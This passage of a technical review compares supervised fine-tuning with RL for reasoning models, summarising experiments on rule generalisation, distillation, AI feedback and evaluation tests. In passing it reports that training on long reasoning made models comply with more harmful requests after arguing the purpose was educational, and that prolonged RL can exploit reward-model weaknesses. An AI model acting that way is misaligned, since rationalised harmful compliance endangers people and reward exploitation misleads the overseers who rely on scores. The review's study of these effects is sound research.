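Every training prompt for the card game included the rule that face cards count as 10, so a model could ignore the rule without raising its SFT loss. Lin and colleagues tested for this by stating a new rule in the prompt and scoring the answers by the old one. Llama 3.1 8B solved 68% of these games, almost as many as under the training rule. The model could still play the game, but it used the old card values even when the prompt gave new ones.

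They then varied the training prompts. In Sokoban, each example named the four moves with different random words. In the card game, the face cards took several values, none above 10. They also tried demonstrations that included a chain of thought.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Face cards are 10 | Face cards are 5 | Face cards are 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
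| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on chains of thought | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT on chains of thought, varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Training on varied prompts taught the model to use the stated rule, but it still failed when the rule introduced larger numbers. When the training data also included chains of thought, it could handle those too. In Sokoban, when the prompt used arbitrary symbols for the moves, Qwen2.5-7B solved 22% of puzzles after training on chains of thought alone, 84% after training on answers with varied prompts, and 100% after training with both varied prompts and chains of thought. RL reached 55% on the same test.

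These results refute the claim that SFT can't generalise to new rules, at least on these two tasks. They are weaker evidence that SFT is as good as RL. The RL baseline was sometimes poor; for example, Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL. The team also chose the best checkpoint for each method using the same tests that it reports. And the chains of thought came from a Qwen3-8B model that the team had trained with RL on each task, so the SFT models were copying reasoning learned through RL.

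### A dip before the gain

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that some earlier studies stopped training too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, correct reasoning from Qwen3-32B. After one pass over the data, the model had improved a lot at mathematics and less at other reasoning, and had become worse at following instructions, which resembled Huan and colleagues' results.

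They then continued training for eight passes. On several tests outside mathematics, scores first fell, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Answers first grew much longer, and the model kept returning to unproductive ideas. Later, its answers became shorter and more accurate. The model seems to have picked up the length of the demonstrations before it learned to use the reasoning in them.

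Repetition helped even when the total amount of training stayed the same. The team compared eight passes over 2,500 examples with one pass over 20,000, using the same number of updates and the same batch size. The model trained on repeated examples scored 59.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 46.8% for the model trained on a single pass. If SFT only memorised its examples, repetition should not have improved answers to science questions. But with 16 passes and a high, constant learning rate, scores fell on most tests, including mathematics.

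The choice of data mattered at least as much.

| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | Coding | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| NuminaMath | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

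The arithmetic game Countdown contains almost no science or advanced mathematics, yet training on it improved performance in both. Ren and colleagues suggest that habits such as checking a result or going back to try another approach transfer to other subjects. Training on NuminaMath, whose solutions vary in quality, worsened every score in the table. Wu and colleagues had used the same collection for their mathematics experiments, so dynamic fine-tuning may have helped partly by reducing the influence of poor demonstrations.

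Stronger base models gained more. The same mathematics data raised the coding score of the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base only from 29.1% to 31.0%. Weaker models often learned to write long answers without reasoning much better. Training on long reasoning also made models comply with more harmful requests, sometimes after writing out an argument that the purpose was educational. This increase was much smaller when the demonstrations left out the reasoning.

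These gains are measured against the base model, so they show that SFT can transfer but not that it transfers as well as RL. Training time also can't explain everything Huan and colleagues found. Their SFT model scored 2.3 on HaluEval, while one of Ren and colleagues' models, trained from the same base model, scored 75.2 after a single pass. Differences in prompts or scoring are a more likely cause of this gap.

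Longer training doesn't always help, either. When every training prompt stated the same rule, Lin and colleagues saw scores under new instructions rise briefly and then collapse. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Jin and colleagues (2025) in which performance on unfamiliar tasks also rose before it fell. More passes over the demonstrations seem to help when the demonstrations contain a method that is hard to learn, and to do harm when they contain a shortcut.

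### Giving SFT as much data as RL

RL usually learns from far more answers than SFT does. In a typical run, the model makes eight attempts at every problem, while an SFT dataset often has one solution to each. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of RL's advantage comes from this difference.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 general reasoning benchmarks in areas such as science, planning and everyday physics. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, they collected answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from the Qwen2.5-7B model they had just trained with RL.

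| SFT data | Answers from Qwen3-14B | Answers from the RL-trained model | Best mixture tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per problem, about 15,000 in all | 34.9 | 38.7 | 40.1 |
| As many answers as RL used, about 138,000 in all | 36.7 | 43.7 | 44.4 |

In the best mixture, 70% of the answers came from the RL-trained model in the smaller dataset and 90% in the larger one, and the rest came from Qwen3-14B.

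With one answer per problem, SFT matched RL at mathematics but was clearly behind on general reasoning. The team first kept only the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved during RL, which improved general reasoning even though it made the dataset smaller. Including as many correct answers as RL had produced, about 39,600, then brought SFT almost level with RL. Adding about 98,600 incorrect answers closed the rest of the gap.

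The benefit of leaving out unsolved problems fits an explanation in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that take images as input. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong. RL therefore trains mostly on problems of medium difficulty, while SFT trains on every problem in its dataset. The paper proposes filtering SFT data in a similar way.

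As in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, many of the incorrect answers contained useful reasoning. Hou and colleagues had two other models grade 10,000 of the incorrect answers from each source, and these models rated the reasoning correct or mostly correct in 82% to 91% of cases. But the incorrect answers were no more useful than correct ones, since replacing about 10,000 of them with new correct answers left the average about the same, at 43.4.

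The team also checked whether the larger dataset helped only because it meant more training. With the same computing power, training repeatedly on a smaller set of answers gave worse results than training once on the full set. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, found that repetition beats variety. They used far fewer examples and longer reasoning, so repetition may matter more until the model has learned the basic method.

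Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of variety to rare solution methods. They had a model label the method used in each answer and found 138 in total, such as parity arguments and generating functions. The RL-trained model's data covered 101 of these methods with one answer per problem and 132 with eight. When they removed answers that used rare methods, the fine-tuned model used such methods less often on other subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the number of correct answers that used them fell from 108 to 40. This supports the idea that SFT passes these methods on, but the numbers are small for a benchmark with about 12,000 questions, so rare methods probably explain only part of the improvement.

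They also prove, for a very simple one-layer model, that RL learns all the correct methods about equally, while SFT learns them in proportion to how often they appear. SFT then fails on new problems that need a rare method. The proof assumes that RL maximises the total probability of all correct answers without having to find them by sampling. In practice RL does have to sample answers, so it can miss a correct method that the model almost never tries.

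The mixture's lead over RL, 44.4 to 43.8, is about one standard error. Hou and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, so another run could reverse the order. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture and RL were again almost equal, at 42.6 and 42.5. It is safer to conclude that SFT matched RL than that it did better.

Even that result depended on RL. The best SFT data came mostly from a model already trained with RL, and the team used the record of the RL run to decide which problems to keep and how many correct answers to include for each. With answers from Qwen3-14B alone, nine times as much data raised the average by less than two points, and SFT stayed seven points behind RL. The experiment shows that the SFT loss can transfer the results of RL, but not that a developer could have skipped RL.

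### How much of the average is answer format?

MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, and after SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem it scored 1.1%. A model that had forgotten everything could still score about 10% by guessing, so this one more likely stopped giving its answers in a form that the scoring software could read. Scores on the related benchmark MMLU-Pro+ followed the same pattern, dropping from 21.0% to 0.8%.

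We can check how much this matters by leaving both benchmarks out of the average.

| Model, with one answer per problem for SFT | All 12 benchmarks | Without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT on the 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |

RL's lead over the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's answers shrinks from 8.9 to 3.0 points, and its lead over the mixture nearly disappears. Much of the apparent failure to generalise came from two benchmarks that may have understated the SFT models' knowledge. Some of the later improvement from training on 138,000 answers may likewise come from learning to finish an answer properly.

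RL's gain is also concentrated in two benchmarks. It added 27 points on a planning benchmark and 32 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks on which the base model scored 10.9. On the remaining eight benchmarks, RL added an average of 1.7 points. Better formatting is a real improvement because people need answers in a usable form, but it is not the same as transferring mathematical reasoning to other subjects.

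### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation combines SFT's token-by-token signal with RL's use of the model's own text. The student writes an answer, and a teacher model then computes how probable it would have made each of the student's tokens. Training minimises the average of

Σ log( π_student(y_t) / π_teacher(y_t) )

over the student's own answers, which is the reverse KL divergence. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token adds 3.9 to the loss. If both give it 0.5, it adds nothing. Because the teacher judges the student's text, mistakes included, the student can learn what to do after going wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell had proposed a similar remedy for accumulating errors in 2011, in which an expert labels the situations that the learner reaches by itself.

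The Qwen team's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 compares on-policy distillation with RL. Both runs started from an 8-billion-parameter student that had already been trained on teachers' answers and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which had itself been through RL.

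The method can also repair forgetting. In 2025, Kevin Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen3 model on a company's internal documents mixed with ordinary chat data, and its IFEval score fell from 85% to 79%. They then used the original model as the teacher, which raised the score to 83% without erasing what the model had learned from the documents.

Hou and colleagues note that by 2026 researchers had extended the idea to self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student. The teacher copy needs some advantage, such as access to a correct solution or written feedback on the student's attempt. Apertus 1.5 used self-distillation in its last training stage, and its benchmark average showed no sign of broad forgetting.

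On-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models often don't provide. These probabilities may also be unreliable when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would generate. A student that starts far behind the teacher therefore usually needs ordinary SFT first, as the Qwen3 student did.

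## When is supervised fine-tuning enough?

Ordinary SFT is simpler than RL or on-policy distillation. It needs a file of demonstrations, but no reward model, automatic checker or access to a teacher's token probabilities. It is most likely to be enough by itself when:

- the demonstrations cover the tasks that users will bring
- the model can already do those tasks some of the time
- the demonstrations come from a strong teacher, and the developer has removed the bad ones
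- nothing important depends on the model telling a good answer from a near miss, or knowing when to abstain.

Sorting customers' messages into 20 categories usually meets all of these conditions. A developer can collect examples of every category, a modern base model already sorts many messages correctly, staff can check the labels, and unclear messages can have their own category. A medical assistant that answers open questions fails the last condition, no matter how good its demonstrations are.

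### Familiar tasks and a capable base model

A small dataset can be enough if it closely resembles the task. Narrow imitation data improved LLaMA's answers to factual questions, while a much larger set of general conversations made them worse. Adding just 30 examples to LIMA's training data made it much better at conversation.

To test whether a model already has an ability, a developer can sample many answers to each test problem before fine-tuning and count how many are right. A few correct answers suggest that it does, provided the model didn't just guess. Finding none is harder to interpret, because a model that solves a problem 4% of the time will fail 64 attempts in a row about 7% of the time.

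Weak students tend to gain less from the same demonstrations. The ten worked solutions that greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B did almost nothing for a Mistral model of the same size, and Yu and colleagues list several studies in which weak models struggled to learn from long chains of thought. Some researchers mix in shorter solutions or use a smaller teacher, while others train a medium-sized model first and have it write the demonstrations for the small one. Yu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which stronger teachers did not necessarily produce better students, and teachers that reasoned fairly directly towards an answer could work better than those that explored many branches.

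### A better teacher or a better critic?

A developer can use a strong model as a teacher, which writes answers for SFT, or as a critic, which compares answers to produce preference pairs for DPO or RL. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) found that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from combining a weak teacher with a strong critic.

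The experiments compared two ways of training models on about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT. The standard procedure was SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 choosing the better of two answers to each prompt. The alternative was SFT alone, on GPT-4's answers to all of the prompts. The base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families, and GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval.

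After SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, training on feedback from GPT-4 typically raised the win rate by more than 10 points, although Llama 7B gained much less. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

| Training of Mistral 7B | Gain in win rate over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers |
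|---|---|
| RL with GPT-4 as critic, best run | 3.4 points |
| DPO with GPT-4 as critic | 14.4 points |
| SFT on GPT-4's answers | about 20 points |

The RL figure may be too low, because the team had limited computing power and trained only a LoRA adapter in that stage.

Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a toy problem with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Feedback on the student's answers improves the student, but the student still does worse than a model that copies the teacher, because the comparisons contain hardly any excellent answers to reinforce.

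We can see the difficulty in the formula for the best model under RL with a KL penalty:

π(y) ∝ π_student(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Here r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the student gives a mediocre answer half the time and an excellent one once in a million attempts, and the excellent answer scores 1 point higher. With β = 0.1, RL multiplies the odds of the excellent answer relative to the mediocre one by e^10, or about 22,000. The excellent answer is still only 4% as likely as the mediocre one. SFT can train on the excellent answer directly, so the student doesn't have to produce it first.

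This explanation doesn't fully fit the real experiments, where one answer in each pair came from the teacher. When the teacher was GPT-4, every pair contained an excellent answer, but DPO still added little. As the critic, GPT-4 probably chose the GPT-4 answer nearly every time, so the label added almost no information beyond what SFT on that answer would provide.

The judge was always the model that had written the most successful demonstrations, so it may have favoured its own style. The models trained on feedback had a similar advantage because they had learned from the same judge's preferences. Win rates on AlpacaEval don't show that SFT is enough for factual accuracy, calibration or abstention.

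Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback, where the generation-verification gap may be wider. Comparing two answers can take a language model more compute than writing one, because it has to process both.

### Reasoning from a thousand examples

Imitation has been especially successful at teaching models to reason at length. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

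| Model with 32 billion parameters | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with longer thinking | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

To make the model think longer, the team's software stopped it from ending its reasoning and added the word "Wait", which sometimes led it to find a mistake. This raised the AIME 2024 score from 15 right answers to 17 out of only 30, a gain well within the margin of error. The improvement from eight to 15 after SFT is more convincing, especially since the other two benchmarks also improved.

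The team chose the 1,000 examples from a pool of about 59,000, looking for difficult, cleanly formatted questions from many subjects. Choosing at random, or only by length or variety, gave AIME 2024 scores that were about 30% worse on average. Training on the whole pool was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000. Yu and colleagues cite LIMO, another project from 2025, as further evidence that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples can bring out reasoning.

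*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the s1 result that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. That is plausible, but the student model had also been through post-training. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored much higher with 800 times as many examples, so 1,000 examples probably don't bring out everything that SFT can. However, the two models also had different teachers.

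The s1 data also show that two of the conditions for SFT can be less strict than they sound. For most of the dataset, Muennighoff and colleagues removed every question that the student or a smaller Qwen model had answered correctly. So the student didn't need to solve the training problems reliably beforehand, though it presumably needed the simpler skills they combine.

The teacher's answers didn't all have to be right, either. A grading model judged only 53.6% of them correct, which the team accepted because it wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. Checking is much more important for short factual answers than for long solutions, because the student can't learn anything useful from a short answer that is wrong.

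### Distilled models in 2026

By January 2026, a much smaller model could do better with more data. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train a 4-billion-parameter student on about 448,000 answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and added no RL stage of their own.

| Model | AIME 2025 | Coding (LiveCodeBench v6) | GPQA Diamond |
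|---|---|---|---|
| The student before distillation, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47.4% | 35.1% | 62.5% |
| After 105,000 answers sampled at low temperature | 74.0% | 50.6% | 67.7% |
| After 330,000 more, sampled at high temperature | 83.0% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| After 12,700 answers begun by the student and finished by the teacher | 83.3% | 67.5% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, Alibaba's own reasoning version | 81.3% | 55.2% | 65.8% |
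| Qwen3-32B | 72.9% | not reported | 68.4% |

The distilled model also beat POLARIS-4B-Preview, a model of the same size that scored 79.4% on AIME 2025 after large-scale RL. The other developers reported their own models' scores, so differences of a few points may reflect the test conditions.

Distillation added 36 points on AIME 2025 but only 6 on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge of science. This fits the earlier evidence that a student model can learn a way of working from demonstrations more easily than it can learn a large body of facts.

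The team gave priority to answers to which the teacher assigned high probability and the student low probability. With 50,000 mathematics examples, this raised the AIME 2025 score from 76.1% to 79.2%. Doubling the number of randomly chosen answers instead gave 78.9%. Dynamic fine-tuning does almost the opposite, since it gives the least weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability. Such a token may be noise or something the student needs to learn, and the teacher's confidence helps distinguish the two.

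Yan and colleagues removed answers that were too long or repetitive, that called software tools, or that lacked either reasoning or a final answer. None of the filters they describe for the main dataset checks whether the answer is right.

The last training stage addressed exposure bias. The team had the student answer 50,000 of its own training questions, and 15,000 of its answers were more than 1.5 times as long as the teacher's. They cut those answers off in the second half, had the teacher finish them, and trained the student on the results that passed a quality filter. This improved every score in the table, but by less than a point. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that a teacher's signal was most useful on the student's failed attempts, and that the best teacher setup depended on the task and the student.

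These successes still depend on RL, because the teachers had usually learned reasoning from it. OpenAI used RL to train gpt-oss-120b. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained one version of their model with RL and no SFT, which reached 77.9% on AIME 2024. They argue that human solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so it's better to let a model discover these habits through RL and then teach them to other models by distillation. Most of the data in the November 2026 comparison where SFT matched RL also came from a model trained with RL.

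In 2025, DeepSeek reported that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 did better than one trained directly with RL. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the reverse in its own comparison on Qwen2.5-32B. Cost is another reason to choose distillation, which *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) describes as a way to transfer reasoning developed through expensive RL in frontier models to smaller models that are cheaper to run.

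### Where a later stage still helps

After a strong SFT stage, further RL may add little on problems with checkable answers and much more on qualities people judge by comparing responses. The DeepSeek team reported R1's scores before and after its final round of RL, which used both general prompts and reasoning problems.

| Benchmark | After the last SFT stage | After the final RL |
|---|---|---|
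| AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 had already been trained with a lot of RL on reasoning problems, which left less room for improvement in mathematics and coding. Language models judge the answers in ArenaHard and AlpacaEval, so some of the gains on these benchmarks may be in style.

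More RL isn't always better, even for tasks like writing, because a model trained for too long can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a reward model. For tasks where the DeepSeek team couldn't reliably score answers, it used demonstrations made with human annotators and ran RL for only a few hundred steps.

A developer with a limited data budget has to decide how to divide it between demonstrations and preference pairs. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied this choice in more than 1,000 training runs. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. They split budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples in different proportions between SFT and later DPO.

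Using only demonstrations worked best with fewer than about 1,000 examples. With more examples, scores generally improved as the share of preference pairs grew. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter of them for SFT worked as well as training on 20,000 with three quarters for SFT.

Skipping SFT worked badly, particularly in mathematics. The base model often answered in a word or phrase, and DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model made it hard for the model to learn to write out the steps. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT first improved performance on tests such as GSM8K by 15–20%. In a separate summary, Raghavendra explains that after some SFT, the weaker signal from preference data can improve the answers instead of teaching a new answer style.

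Buying preference pairs helped in Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter's experiments, but in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, about 46,000 demonstrations did at least as well as 4,600 demonstrations and 41,400 pairs. The quality of the demonstrations may explain much of the difference. For summarisation, Raghavendra and colleagues used summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, which a careful judge could often improve on. In school mathematics, where GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations, even the best division of the budget was only modestly better than SFT alone.

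The best mix of demonstrations and preference pairs also depends on price. With GPT-4o, each mathematics demonstration cost the team $0.0023 and each preference label cost $0.0011, so $11.50 would buy either 5,000 demonstrations or 1,000 demonstrations and about 8,400 labeled pairs. For human annotators, the team estimated that a demonstration costs one to two times as much as a preference label. After some initial SFT, pairs were still the better purchase at most of the price ratios tested, but not when demonstrations were much cheaper. The study assumed that prompts were free and trained for one task at a time, so the threshold of 1,000 examples is only a rough guide for a general assistant.

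### A test with held-out pairs

Developers can test whether SFT has taught their model to separate good answers from near misses. They need a few hundred prompts outside the training data, each with a good answer and a plausible but worse one. The two answers should match in tone and format, but the worse one should contain an important error, such as a wrong dose or an invalid step in a proof. Errors the model actually makes are the most useful, because how it ranks answers it would never write may not affect users.

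The score for each answer is its average log-probability per token:

s(y) = (1/n) · Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where n is the number of tokens. Without the division by n, the test would favour short answers. For example, suppose the good answer has 40 tokens and a total log-probability of −60, and the worse one has 20 tokens and a total of −36. The worse answer has the higher total, but the good one has the higher average, −1.5 against −1.8.

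The result is the share of pairs in which the good answer has the higher score. If the model gets 270 of 500 pairs right, the rate is 54%, with a standard error of

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 500) = 0.022

or 2.2 points. That isn't clearly above chance, since random choices would land at least this far from 50% about 8% of the time. With 300 right, the rate would be 60%, more than four standard errors above chance. A developer who wants a good chance of detecting a true rate of 54% needs about 1,200 pairs.

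It also helps to run the test on the same pairs with the model from before SFT. Suppose that model got 250 right, and SFT corrected 40 of its mistakes but introduced 20 new ones. The net gain of 20 has a standard error of about √(40 + 20), or 7.7, so the gain is fairly strong evidence that SFT improved the ranking, even though the final rate of 54% is not clearly above chance.

SFT may have worked even if the model ranks the pairs at a rate near chance. Models trained with DPO can rank fixed texts poorly and still write better answers than before. The developer should also have experts grade a few hundred fresh answers. If few of them are near misses, SFT may be enough despite the poor result on the pairs. If near misses are common but the model ranks the pairs well, it may help to sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If the model does badly on both tests, it probably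 needs training with contrast.

### Calibration, abstention and new wording

The developer should also compare the model's confidence with its accuracy, because the pair test can't show whether that confidence is reliable. If 150 of 200 answers with about 90% confidence are right, the accuracy is 75% with a standard error of 3 points, so the model is clearly overconfident. SFT affects token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between samples differently, so the developer should test whichever measure the finished system will use.

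An abstention test needs both questions the model can answer and questions it can't. The answerable questions can cover facts that the base model recalls consistently. The unanswerable ones can cover invented people, as well as real facts that the base model never recalls in many attempts. If the fine-tuned model abstains on 80 of 100 unanswerable questions and 5 of 100 answerable ones, it has learned something about the limits of its knowledge. If it abstains on 50 of each, it has learned only to say "I don't know" half the time.

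A developer can test generalisation by rewording the prompts without changing the task and, separately, by changing a rule stated in the prompts. A model that scores 90% on the original prompts, 88% on the reworded ones and 20% under a new rule has probably learned to ignore the rule, unless the low score comes from wrongly formatted answers.

| Test result | What to try first |
|---|---|
| The base model almost never succeeds | a stronger base model, or more pretraining on the subject |
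| Near misses are common and the model ranks pairs at chance | DPO with the model's own mistakes as the rejected answers, or RL if a reliable check exists |
| Confidence is too high but still ranks right answers above wrong ones | temperature scaling, or fewer passes over the data |
| Confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones | training on whether the model's own answers were correct |
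| The model guesses at unanswerable questions | "I don't know" labels matched to what it knows, or RL that scores abstaining above a wrong answer |
| Accuracy drops when the wording or a rule changes | more varied prompts, and demonstrations with reasoning |

If RL will follow SFT, the checkpoint that scores best after SFT may not be the best starting point. Yu and colleagues cite several studies in which earlier SFT checkpoints gave better results after RL, and one that recommends choosing a checkpoint by its loss on held-out demonstrations or by pass@k with a large k. They also report that SFT before RL tended to help weak image-and-text models but could harm strong ones.
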